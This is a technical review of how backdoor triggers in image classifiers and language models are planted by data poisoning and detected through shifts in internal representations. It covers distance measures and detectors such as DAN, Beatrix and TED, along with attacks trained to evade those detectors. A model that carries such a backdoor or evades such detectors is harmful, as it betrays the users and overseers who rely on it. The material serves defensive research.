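# Detecting backdoor triggers in neural networks through shifts in embedding space

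## Backdoors, representations and why a trigger leaves a trace

A backdoor is a hidden rule in a trained neural network that changes the network's behaviour when the input contains a trigger, which may be a pattern in an image, a word, a phrase or a topic. On clean inputs, which lack the trigger, the network behaves normally, so testing its accuracy on them does not reveal the backdoor. One large family of detection methods therefore examines the vectors that the network computes between input and output. A trigger often moves these vectors away from those of clean inputs. Clean inputs also produce vectors that differ from one another, so much of the work in detection is distinguishing this ordinary variation from the shift caused by a trigger.

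The best-known image example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The researchers pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto training photographs of stop signs and labelled those photographs as speed-limit signs. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on clean photographs, although accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. In this attack, "speed limit" is the target class, which is the label a backdoored classifier gives to inputs that contain the trigger (triggered inputs).

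In text, the trigger can be a rare string of letters. In *Expose Backdoors on the Way*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied a version of the language model BERT that classifies film reviews as negative or positive. The trigger was "mn" and the target class was "positive", so the model labelled a negative review as positive when "mn" was inserted somewhere in it.

Attackers usually install such a rule by poisoning the training data. In the basic method, described in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), the attacker takes ordinary examples from outside the target class, adds the trigger and gives them the target label. The content of each poisoned example contradicts its label, so only the trigger connects the two. Few poisoned examples are needed. In *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a small square was added to 600 of 50,000 handwritten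 digits, which were all relabelled as 7. The resulting network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of triggered ones as 7. For large language models, the number needed seems to depend little on the size of the training set. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents compromised models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. *SoK* (2025), a survey of backdoor defences, points out that an attacker with enough access can instead tamper with the training code or the weights.

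### Representations and why they cluster

A network transforms its input in layers, and each layer outputs a vector of numbers. That vector is the input's representation at that layer; many papers use the word "embedding" for the same thing. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, write a classifier as

F(x) = softmax(L(R(x))),

where R(x) is the representation at the last layer but one, L turns it into one score per class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Everything that decides the label passes through R(x). Two inputs with nearly the same representation therefore get nearly the same scores.

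In well-trained classifiers, inputs with the same label mostly have similar representations, although in principle they could lie far apart. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan et al., 2020) measured how much the last-layer representations of training examples vary within a class, relative to the differences between classes, and found that this ratio shrank as training went on. The representations in each class gather around their average, called the centroid, and late in training the network comes close to choosing the class with the nearest centroid.

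Complete collapse would hinder a detector, because triggered inputs and genuine members of the target class would have the same representation. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) found in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that collapse is not complete. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and merged the classes in pairs, so that aeroplanes and dogs, for instance, shared one label. The trained network's representations formed five tight clusters, but the two original classes in each cluster still formed separate subclusters, even after 1,000 passes through the data. They used these subclusters to reconstruct the ten labels well enough to reach 93% accuracy on test images. A poisoned target class resembles one of these merged classes because it contains both genuine members and triggered inputs from other classes. But subclusters alone don't show that a class is poisoned,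 since the ones in this experiment formed without a backdoor.

### Why training amplifies the trigger

A small trace can survive, but there is reason to expect a large one, because the trigger alone predicts the target label. Every example with the yellow square in the poisoned training set is labelled "speed-limit sign", whatever else the photograph shows. A feature that responds to the square lowers the training error, so training strengthens it. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) made this argument and checked it on 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned examples that shared a label. The two groups overlapped in raw pixels, because ordinary photographs differ from one another far more than a small mark can change them. They separated clearly in the network's representations, but only along a suitable direction, which the spectral signature method looks for.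 The lengths of the representation vectors still overlapped substantially.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, worked out the amplification exactly for a very small model, a single neuron that computes

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second squares one feature of the input, u·x, and weights it by β. Suppose the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class with a trigger of strength α. In a purely linear model, poisoning tilts w by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger also shifts the input by α, so it changes the output in proportion to πα². If the feature u lines up with the trigger, poisoning turns the second term into a trigger detector. Its weight β, which is zero without poison, grows as πα², and the squared feature contributes another α², so the effect on the output grows as πα⁴.

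The difference in exponent matters most when few examples are poisoned. With a hundredth as many poisoned examples, the linear model needs a trigger ten times as strong, while the model with a learned feature needs one only about 3.2 times as strong. In a simulation based on the handwritten digits 3 and 8, with 1% of one class poisoned and α = 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it. The derivation assumes the best alignment between feature and trigger. When Seddik and Seddik trained the feature by gradient descent, it reached between 60% and 95% of that alignment. The result also covers only a single neuron, so it makes amplification in deep networks plausible but does not prove it.

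Gu and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network and found three groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was in the image. The trigger did not affect the layer's other neurons.

### A trigger with no traffic sign

If the network has learned the trigger as a separate feature, the trigger should work even when there is nothing else to recognise. Tang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. They pasted a small box onto 200 images from a single class, 0.5% of the training data, and gave them the target label. After training, they put the box on random images that belonged to none of the classes. The network assigned at least 98.7% of these trigger-only images to the target class, averaged over five runs.

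Real signs were harder to override. The same networks classified 99.6% of triggered images from the poisoned source class as the target class, but only 54.6% of those from all classes. Increasing the poisoned examples from that one class tenfold, to 2,000, raised the second figure only to 67.1%, while spreading 2,000 examples over ten source classes raised it to 95.8%. The sign evidently weakens the trigger's effect, and the network learns to ignore the sign mainly when the poisoned examples include many different signs. For a detector, this means the same trigger can cause a larger shift in some inputs than in others.

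Tang and colleagues plotted the representations along the two directions in which they varied most. Triggered images from two different source classes were mixed together but separate from the clean images of the target class, even though the network gave all of them the same label.

In practice, the comparison with clean inputs from the target class matters most, because the defender does not know an input's true class. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, found that a trigger moved CIFAR-10 images from all nine other classes into a compact region near the target class. A triggered ship, for example, lies far from clean ships and close to clean aeroplanes. Because the network labels it an aeroplane, the defender would naturally compare it with clean aeroplanes, and that gap can be small even when the shift from the true class is very large.

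A visible gap in embedding space does not prove that anyone planted a backdoor. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that, without further assumptions, the distinction between a trigger and a naturally occurring feature is largely artificial. If nearly every ship in a data set has water behind it, water predicts the label "ship" in much the same way as a yellow square used as a trigger predicts its label. The paper proposes assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data, which is reasonable for many attacks but not guaranteed to hold.

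### From a shift to a decision

Every detector based on these shifts uses a representation, usually taken from one or more layers, and a reference set of data believed to be clean, which defines what normal representations look like. The detector measures the distance between a new representation and the reference set, then compares it with the baseline variability, which is how much this distance varies when no trigger is present.

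An invented example shows why the last step is needed. Suppose a traffic-sign network gives each image a representation of just two numbers, and the centroid of the clean speed-limit signs is (4, 1). Five other clean speed-limit signs lie at distances 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3 from it. Their mean distance is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2. A new image, which the network also calls a speed-limit sign, has the representation (5.2, 2.6). Its distance from the centroid is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0. The z-score is this value minus the clean mean, divided by the clean standard deviation:

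z = (2.0 − 1.0) / 0.2 = 5.

If the defender flags everything above 3, the image is flagrantly suspicious. Now suppose the clean signs had been more varied, at distances 0.25, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 and 1.75. The mean is still 1.0, but the standard deviation is 0.5, and the same new image scores only 2 and passes. Nothing about the image or its distance has changed. And in the first case a clean but unusual sign, photographed at night perhaps, at a distance of 1.7 would score 3.5 and set off a false alarm. (Five images are of course far too few for real use, and plain distance is a crude choice. Many detectors use Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much clean data vary in each direction.)

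### What the defender holds

A training set collected from untrusted sources may be poisoned, and if it is, it already contains the triggered inputs. To find the poisoned examples, or at least the class that contains them, a defender can train a network on the data, compute a representation for every example, and look within each label for a group that is separate from the rest. Spectral signatures and SCAn (Tang et al.) both work this way.

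Chen and colleagues assume that a company that has downloaded a finished model cannot get the original training data but does have a small clean validation set. The defender has to judge each input as it arrives, without having seen the trigger. The worked example above is a case of this task. STRIP works in the same setting, but it blends each input with other images and uses the predicted labels instead of a distance between representations.

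Detection is hardest when the defender has a suspect model but no known trigger and no triggered inputs. The defender must then find something that causes a shift before measuring it. Neural Cleanse, which Goldblum and colleagues describe in their survey, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images to each label in turn, on the reasoning that a backdoor makes one label unusually easy to reach. A method that catches nearly every triggered input in a stream may still be unable to detect a backdoor when all the inputs are clean.

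### Counting the errors

The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that a detector flags as triggered, and the miss rate is the share of triggered inputs that it accepts as clean. Many papers call the false alarm rate the false rejection rate (FRR) and the miss rate the false acceptance rate (FAR). FAR therefore refers to misses, although it looks like an abbreviation of "false alarm rate". Gao and colleagues report an FAR below 1% for STRIP at a preset FRR of 1%, which means that STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered inputs with a threshold set to flag 1% of clean ones. Other papers, such as *MDTD* (2023), treat "triggered" as the positive result, so their false positive rate is the false alarm rate.

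A detector with a low false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms. *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (2019) assumes that triggered inputs are very rare compared with legitimate ones, which seems right for most deployed systems. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a service that receives 100,000 clean inputs a day produces 1,000 false alarms. If ten triggered inputs arrive on the same day and the detector catches them all, about 99% of its alarms are false.

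Both rates depend on where the defender sets the threshold, but AUROC does not. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. Chen and colleagues used it to compare the twelve layers of BERT. For one attack triggered by a rare word, AUROC was 54% at the first layer and 100% at the seventh. For another attack, it was 100% at the first layer and 86% at the last, and no single layer was best for both.

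A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable detector. Suppose 3% of clean inputs are so unusual that they score above every triggered input, and the rest score below every triggered input. The AUROC is then 97%. But a defender who tolerates false alarms on only 1% of clean inputs must set the threshold above most of the unusual ones, and will therefore miss every triggered input.

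## Ways to measure distance between representations

In the traffic-sign example, the shift was the straight-line distance between an image's representation and the centroid. Detectors use several other measures, and the choice matters because a trigger that causes a large shift by one measure may cause almost none by another. Let z be the representation of a new input and μ the centroid of the reference set, each a vector of d numbers. The straight-line measure is Euclidean distance:

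Euclidean distance = √((z₁ − μ₁)² + … + (z_d − μ_d)²).

Euclidean distance needs only the centroid of the clean representations, so it works even with very few clean inputs. However, it counts a shift of one unit the same in every direction, including directions in which clean inputs hardly vary. It also treats features as independent, as *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. If two features nearly always rise together, it counts one ordinary change in the input twice.

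Cosine distance uses only the angle between two vectors:

cosine distance = 1 − (z·μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖),

where ‖z‖ is the length of z. The result is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. This helps when length varies for harmless reasons, and in one backdoored language model *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) got a clearer signal from cosine than from Euclidean distance. But a trigger that only lengthens the representation leaves cosine distance at zero. The vectors (4, 1) and (8, 2) are 4.1 apart in a straight line, and their cosine distance is 0.

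### Allowing for the spread of clean data

Mahalanobis distance uses the covariance matrix Σ of the clean data, whose diagonal holds the variance of each feature (the squared standard deviation). The other entries record how strongly each pair of features rises and falls together. The formula is

Mahalanobis distance = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)).

Suppose a clean class has its centroid at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 3 on the first axis and 0.5 on the second, and no correlation between them. By Euclidean distance, the point (3, 0) is farther from the centroid than (0, 2), because their distances are 3 and 2. Because the axes are uncorrelated, Mahalanobis distance divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before combining them. This puts (3, 0) at 3/3 = 1 and (0, 2) at 2/0.5 = 4, so (0, 2) is now farther.

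If the class follows a normal distribution, a Euclidean threshold low enough to catch (0, 2) also flags about half of all clean inputs. A Mahalanobis threshold just below 4 catches the same point and flags about one clean input in 3,000.

Mahalanobis distance also accounts for correlation between features. If two features each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both 1.41 from the centroid by Euclidean distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is larger because clean inputs rarely have one feature high and the other low.

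The same scaling can hide a trigger. In the uncorrelated example, a trigger that moves a representation to (6, 0) gives it a Mahalanobis distance of only 2, although the shift is three times as long as the one to (0, 2). *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes this problem in detectors of unfamiliar inputs, where the useful signal can lie mainly in the directions that vary most.

Narrow directions have the opposite problem, because a little noise there raises the score a lot. *Raw-Curve Quantum Fingerprints* (2026), which uses Mahalanobis distance to identify quantum devices, gives a formula for the effect of noise with the same standard deviation σ in every direction. The expected distance grows from D to √(D² + σ² tr(Σ⁻¹)), where tr(Σ⁻¹) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Σ⁻¹. Here that sum is 1/9 + 4, or about 4.1, so noise with σ = 1 moves a representation at the centroid to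 an expected distance of about 2, almost entirely because of the narrow axis. The added noise from a grainier camera might be enough to cause false alarms.

Mahalanobis distance also describes a class by one centroid and one ellipse. If the class has two separate groups, the centroid may lie in the empty space between them, and an input at the centroid scores zero. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, found that about 60% of the individual features they tested did not follow the bell curve that usually justifies the ellipse. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that scores depended heavily on the length of the representation vector, so unfamiliar inputs with short vectors systematically passed as normal. Scaling all vectors to the same length before measuring distance improved detection.

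### When clean inputs are scarce

To use Mahalanobis distance, the defender has to estimate the covariance matrix Σ, which takes a lot of data. For a representation of 512 numbers, a common size in small image classifiers, the matrix has 131,328 separate entries. Suppose the defender has 30 clean images of a class. The differences between those images and their average span at most 29 directions. The estimated variance is exactly zero in the remaining directions, of which there are at least 483, so the estimate of Σ doesn't have the inverse that the distance formula requires.

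With only slightly more samples than dimensions, the estimated covariance matrix can be inverted, but the inverse is unreliable. The smallest estimated variances tend to be much too small, so a new clean input that differs a little in the corresponding directions gets a very large score.

One remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance S with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

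Σ̂ = (1 − λ)S + λνI.

Here ν is the average variance, I is the identity matrix and λ is between 0 and 1. The widely used Ledoit–Wolf method calculates λ from the data. At λ = 1, Mahalanobis distance becomes a rescaled Euclidean distance. *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* used 150 samples of six features, and in one test Ledoit–Wolf set λ to 0.79. Switching from Euclidean to Mahalanobis distance in that test changed the result only from −0.149 to −0.147.

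Shrinkage can make a shift harder to detect. In the two-point example, setting λ = 0.1 raises the distance of (3, 0) from 1 to 1.03 but lowers that of (0, 2) from 4 to 2.41. The second distance falls because shrinkage adds the most artificial variance to the narrow axis, where the shift stood out.

A defender can also use one covariance matrix for all classes, by subtracting each class's centroid from its images' vectors and pooling the results. With 30 images from each of the 43 classes in GTSRB, this gives 1,290 vectors, enough to make the 512-dimensional matrix invertible. The ten classes in CIFAR-10 would give only 300, which is too few. *DUP* (2025), a defence for language models, combines a shared matrix with shrinkage. But a shared matrix assigns the same spread to every class, so the defender is more likely to miss backdoored inputs in tight classes and to flag clean ones in varied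 classes.

The remaining option is to reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most, and the detector keeps only the first few. *TrajGuard* (2026), which detects attempts to bypass a language model's safety training, applies PCA and then shrinkage to the model's representations. However, PCA may discard the direction in which the trigger acts. In the two-point example, keeping one direction leaves only the wide axis, so (0, 2) coincides with the centroid.

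### Distance to neighbours

Nearest-neighbour distance is the Euclidean distance from z to the closest clean representation. Using the k-th closest instead makes the result less dependent on one unusual reference input. The measure requires no centroid or covariance matrix, so an input in the gap between two groups of a class correctly gets a high score.

One difficulty is that a single threshold has to serve regions of different density. A distance of 0.5 is suspicious where clean representations are 0.1 apart and ordinary where they are 0.5 apart. Local outlier factor (LOF) corrects for this by comparing the density around an input with the density around its neighbours. Let r(b) be the distance from a clean point b to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The reachability distance from a to b is

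reach(a, b) = max(r(b), Euclidean distance from a to b),

and the local density ρ(a) is 1 divided by the average reachability distance from a to its k nearest neighbours. Then

LOF(a) = (average of ρ(b) over those neighbours) / ρ(a).

A local outlier factor (LOF) near 1 is normal. In a dense region, where neighbours are 0.1 apart, an input 0.5 from its neighbours has a density of 1/0.5 = 2, while theirs is 1/0.1 = 10, so its LOF is 10/2 = 5. In a sparse region, where neighbours are also 0.5 apart, both densities are 2 and the LOF is 1.

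LOF fails when the reference set contains a tight group of more than k triggered inputs. Their nearest neighbours are then one another, so their densities match, and a new triggered input that falls among them also scores about 1, as a clean input would. The density estimates are also very rough when there are only a few clean inputs per class.

Both neighbour measures get weaker in high dimensions, where the nearest and farthest points tend to be at similar distances. This effect is called distance concentration, and Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) cite it in *TED++* as a reason that neighbour-based detectors fail. For points with 512 independent, normally distributed coordinates, the standard deviation of the distance between two points is only about 3% of the mean. Real representations vary in far fewer independent directions, so the effect on them is milder.

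### Comparing two sets

The simplest comparison between two sets of representations is the difference between their means. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, take clean inputs that a network classifies correctly, add the trigger to each, and average the representations with and without it at a chosen layer. They define the backdoor direction as

v = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖.

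The product v·z measures how far a new input's representation z lies along the direction v. A defender needs triggered inputs to calculate v, and each v applies to only one model and one trigger.

Averaging can also cancel a shift. If a trigger moves half of the inputs by +1 along some axis and the other half by −1, the difference of means is zero. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can still detect the change, because it compares all pairs of points:

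MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y),

where x and x′ come from one set and y and y′ from the other. The kernel k measures similarity. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel k(a, b) = exp(−β‖a − b‖²), which is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart.

The sets {−1, 1} and {0, 0} have the same mean, but the MMD² between them is well above zero. With β = 1, the average similarity is 0.51 within the first set (counting each point's similarity to itself), 1 within the second and 0.37 between them, so MMD² is 0.51 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77.

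The result depends on β. When β is very small, MMD² is nearly proportional to the squared difference of means, so the two sets in the example would look alike again. When β is very large, each point counts as similar only to itself, so the points' positions no longer matter. MMD also needs a set of suspicious inputs, so it is better suited to checking a whole class than to judging one input.

### Beatrix: which features occur together

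Ma and colleagues designed Beatrix for dynamic triggers, which differ from one image to the next. In the attack they mainly studied, a second network generates a trigger for each image, and that trigger rarely works on any other image. They found that with these triggers, triggered and clean representations mixed together and their means differed less clearly.

Beatrix therefore measures which features respond together. In a convolutional layer, each feature has its own grid of responses, called a channel, with one number for each position in the image. Write the layer's output as a matrix v with one row per channel and one column per position. The Gram matrix is

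G = vvᵀ.

Each entry of the Gram matrix is the sum of the position-by-position products of two channels, so it is large when both respond strongly in the same places. For example, with two positions, two channels might be (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a clean image and both (1, 0) in a triggered image. Each channel has the same average in both images, but the Gram entry for the pair rises from 0 to 1.

Beatrix also raises the responses to the power p before multiplying them, then takes the p-th root of the result, which emphasises strong responses. Ma and colleagues tried powers up to nine and found little improvement beyond four.

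With n channels and four powers, this gives 2n(n + 1) numbers per image, far too many to estimate a covariance matrix reliably, so Beatrix examines each number separately. For each class, it computes the median over the clean images and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance from that median. An outlier hardly affects the MAD. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the MAD is 1 and the standard deviation is 39.

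The normal range for each number is the median plus or minus 10 median absolute deviations (MADs). Each number's deviation is its relative distance from the nearest limit of that range, or zero if it falls inside. The image's score is the average deviation over all the numbers, and the defender sets the threshold from the scores of held-out clean images.

With 30 clean images per class, Beatrix caught 99.8% of dynamically triggered images on GTSRB and 99.0% on CIFAR-10. The precision that Ma and colleagues report implies false alarm rates of about 0.2% and 5%, respectively. STRIP caught 23% of the triggered images on GTSRB and 21% on CIFAR-10.

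To find the target class, Beatrix splits each class's images into two groups by score and compares the groups using a version of MMD adapted to small sets of unequal size. Across 43 backdoored GTSRB networks with one target class each, it found 41 target classes and wrongly flagged six of 1,806 clean classes. SCAn found 19 target classes and wrongly flagged 41 clean ones. The two methods performed almost equally well on fixed triggers.

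Beatrix performed worse outside images. On a BERT classifier of toxic comments, at a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 89.8% of inputs whose trigger was a set of look-alike characters and 75.2% of those whose trigger was a generated sentence. Ma and colleagues also trained a backdoored CIFAR-10 model to produce Gram matrices for triggered images that were similar to those for clean images. At one setting, the trigger still worked 94.6% of the time and clean accuracy was 89.8%, but Beatrix caught only 51.7% of triggered images at a 1% false alarm rate.

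Beatrix performed much worse in retests on other attacks. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) used it to find poisoned examples in training data. Beatrix caught 87.2% of them when the trigger was a BadNets patch, 47.6% when it was a faint image blended into the whole picture, and none when it was a low-frequency pattern, with false alarm rates between 5% and 11%. SCAn caught more than 95% in all three cases with almost no false alarms. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) found that a version of Beatrix adapted to image segmentation, where a network labels every pixel, was ineffective.

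In *Robust Backdoor Detection for Deep Learning via Topological Evolution Dynamics*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found a different weakness in Beatrix. They built an attack with dynamic triggers that work only on images from one source class. When a trigger appears in an image from another class, the network still gives the correct label. Beatrix flagged 46.65% of these images on CIFAR-10 and 62.55% on GTSRB, but only about 4% of images without a trigger. It evidently responds to the trigger pattern whether or not the backdoor activates. Mo and colleagues count these detections as false alarms, though a defender looking for any sign of tampering might want to know about them.

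### TED: ranks across the layers

Mo and colleagues proposed topological evolution dynamics (TED), which follows an input's representation through the whole network. For example, if a trigger makes the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the sign's representation still resembles those of other stop signs in the early layers and moves towards those of speed-limit signs only later. The representation of a genuine speed-limit sign should be close to others of its class much earlier.

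TED uses a reference set with several clean inputs from each class. At every layer, it sorts them by distance from the new input and records the rank of the nearest one whose class matches the network's prediction for that input. In an invented example with ten stop signs and ten speed-limit signs as references, a genuine speed-limit sign has the ranks 2, 1, 1, 1 over four layers, while a triggered stop sign that the network calls a speed-limit sign has 9, 11, 6, 1. TED then fits a PCA-based outlier detector to the rank sequences of the clean inputs and flags new sequences that fit poorly. Unlike raw distances, ranks can be compared across layers that differ in size and scale.

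Using 1,000 clean images, TED detected every triggered image in the source-specific dynamic attack on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and handwritten digits. It also flagged about 5% of images without a trigger, the rate Mo and colleagues had aimed for, and at most 4% of images with a harmless trigger. Beatrix did better on CIFAR-10 against the dynamic attack that Ma and colleagues designed it for, detecting 99.0% of triggered images compared with 91.6% for TED.

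The choice of layers mattered in small networks. Testing another source-specific attack on a four-layer network, Mo and colleagues got an AUROC of 74% with the convolutional layers alone and 98% after adding the other layers.

On BERT models that classify tweets as toxic or not, TED caught 92% and 95% of triggered inputs in two attacks, but it also flagged 21% and 19% of clean inputs. DAN, the distance-based detector from Chen and colleagues, flagged 30% and 21% of clean inputs, and STRIP flagged 66% and 49%. TED had the fewest false alarms of the three, but it is of little practical use as a filter because it flags about one in five clean tweets.

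Le and colleagues retested TED with smaller reference sets. The table gives AUROC averaged over nine attacks for TED and their revision of it, TED++.

| Clean images per class | TED, CIFAR-10 | TED++, CIFAR-10 | TED, GTSRB | TED++, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 87.0% | 99.2% | 95.2% | 98.0% |
| 10 | 83.6% | 98.5% | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| 5 | 83.0% | 96.7% | 90.7% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 69.2% | 94.6% | 65.0% | 87.8% |

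Results varied widely around the averages. With 20 images per class on CIFAR-10, TED reached almost 100% on the source-specific dynamic attack and 74% on a source-specific attack with a fixed trigger. With two images per class on GTSRB, AUROC for a blended trigger was 14%, far worse than chance, which means triggered images were usually scored as more normal than clean ones.

Le and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the ranks. A representation can lie far from all clean data and still have a target-class image as its nearest neighbour, which gives it the best possible rank. TED++ therefore estimates a maximum normal distance at each layer from the spacing of the clean images. If the nearest image of the predicted class is farther than this maximum, TED++ gives the input the worst possible rank.

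TED also does poorly when some classes have far more data than others. Across ten tests in *RPP* (2026), TED caught an average of 91% of triggered inputs when classes were balanced and 37% when they were most unbalanced, while its average false alarm rate rose from 10% to 20%. *TED-LaST* (2025), a later revision, addresses attacks designed to distort the neighbour relations TED relies on.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares TED with Mahalanobis distance on language models trained to give a hostile reply when the prompt contains a particular tag. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, after 4,096 training examples, AUROC was 97% for TED and 94% for Mahalanobis distance. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it was 83% for TED and 97% for Mahalanobis distance.

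Gemma was also trained to give a hostile reply when a biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. Although the backdoor worked 97% of the time, AUROC fell to 76% for TED and 55% for Mahalanobis distance. This trigger has no fixed wording, and the model must infer the user's job from an otherwise ordinary biography.

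## Setting the baseline: clean data, normal spread and the threshold

A squared distance of 1,000 may be ordinary in one network and extreme in another, so the defender has to learn what is normal from a reference set of clean data. Part of this set is used to estimate the centre and spread in the distance formula. The defender then scores clean inputs that were left out of those estimates to see how high the detector's output goes when no trigger is present, and sets the threshold from those scores.

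### DAN: one score from twelve layers

DAN (short for "distance-based anomaly score"), the text detector from Chen and colleagues, needs all of this at every layer of the network. BERT adds a marker to the start of each text, and each of its 12 layers computes a vector of 768 numbers for that marker. DAN uses these 12 vectors to represent the text.

At each layer, DAN computes the centroid of the clean texts in each class and a single covariance matrix shared by all classes. Chen and colleagues also tried a separate matrix for each class, but detection hardly changed. For a new text, the raw score Mᵢ at layer i is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centroid, even if the network predicts a different class. A negative review with a trigger may therefore get a low score at an early layer, where it still resembles other negative reviews.

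Raw scores vary in size from layer to layer, so DAN turns each one into a z-score and keeps the largest:

DAN score = the largest value, over the layers i, of (Mᵢ − mᵢ) / sᵢ,

where mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of clean texts' raw scores at layer i. Suppose clean texts average 800 at layer 6, with a standard deviation of 100, and 2,000 at layer 12, with a standard deviation of 500. A new text scores 1,400 at layer 6 and 2,100 at layer 12. The raw score is higher at layer 12, but the z-scores are 6 at layer 6 and 0.2 at layer 12. If no other layer gives more than 6, the DAN score is 6.

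DAN uses every layer because the best layer differs from attack to attack, and a defender who does not know the attack cannot pick it in advance. Results on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, show this variation. For RIPPLES, an attack designed to survive further training by the user, AUROC was 99.23% at layer 6 but 51.79%, barely better than chance, at layer 12. Embedding poisoning (EP), which changes only the vector that the model stores for the trigger word, was almost perfectly detectable in the first six layers, but AUROC fell to 78.61% at the last. When the trigger was a whole sentence, AUROC was close to chance or worse in the first five layers and reached 99.86% at the tenth.

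Chen and colleagues then compared several ways of combining the layers. The table gives miss rates on SST-2, with each threshold set to allow a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data.

| Score | Rare word | Sentence | RIPPLES | EP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest z-score (DAN) | 0.00% | 0.27% | 2.80% | 0.00% | 0.77% |
| Largest raw score | 0.00% | 0.16% | 6.37% | 0.00% | 1.63% |
| Mean z-score | 0.00% | 4.89% | 28.45% | 0.00% | 8.34% |
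| Mean raw score | 0.00% | 0.33% | 19.17% | 0.00% | 4.88% |
| Layer 6 alone | 12.80% | 76.77% | 3.02% | 0.03% | 23.16% |
| Layer 12 alone | 0.03% | 88.69% | 89.49% | 100.00% | 69.55% |

Averaging does worse than taking the maximum because it dilutes a shift that appears in only a few layers. A text with a z-score of 6 at one layer and 0 at the other eleven has a mean of 0.5. Using z-scores helped less consistently, improving the maximum entirely because of RIPPLES and making the mean worse. At layer 12, EP had an AUROC of 78.61%, but none of the triggered reviews scored above the threshold.

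Across six attacks, DAN missed an average of 0.51% of triggered inputs on SST-2, 3.12% on IMDB, which has longer film reviews, and 9.47% on tweets. Its worst result was 30.09%, for EP on tweets. STRIP missed 77.40% on SST-2. Chen and colleagues also trained three backdoored models to keep triggered and clean representations close together at every layer. DAN's miss rate rose to 10.16% for the sentence trigger but stayed below 2% for both word triggers. The training reduced the overall distance between triggered and clean texts, but they remained far apart at certain layers, and DAN could still detect this because it uses the maximum across layers.

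### Splitting the clean data

DAN computes the centroids and covariance matrices from 80% of the clean texts, and the means and standard deviations of the scores from the other 20%. Chen and colleagues explain that with a small clean set, using the same texts for both calculations would cause overfitting, so the false alarm rate on new texts would differ from the rate on the validation texts.

This effect can be large. Suppose a defender has 20 clean inputs, each with a representation of 10 numbers, and uses them to estimate both the centroid and the covariance matrix. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of those 20 inputs is then exactly 10, whatever the data look like, and none of them can exceed 19. If the data are normally distributed, new inputs from the same distribution average about 26, and more than half exceed 19. A defender who set the threshold just above the highest of the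 original 20 scores would therefore flag most new clean inputs.

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDEA* that when there are fewer clean inputs than dimensions, all the inputs used to estimate the covariance matrix lie at the same Mahalanobis distance. Their scores therefore carry no information. The distance is calculated with a generalised inverse of the matrix, which ignores directions in which the clean data did not vary. The *IDEA* detector uses representations of 2,048 numbers and protects GUI agents, models that read a screenshot and an instruction and decide where to click.

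Kou and colleagues therefore divide their clean data into parts. They use about 38% to estimate the centroid and covariance, 20% to set a first threshold on the distance, 19% to set the final threshold, and the rest for testing. They split the data by application, so that screens from one app never appear in both the fitting and the calibration parts. Screens from the same app look alike, so a random split would probably make the calibration screens seem more normal than screens from an unfamiliar app.

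Splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each part. SST-2 has 872 validation reviews, so DAN's 80% is about 700 reviews, and 174 remain for the scores.

### A retest with much worse results

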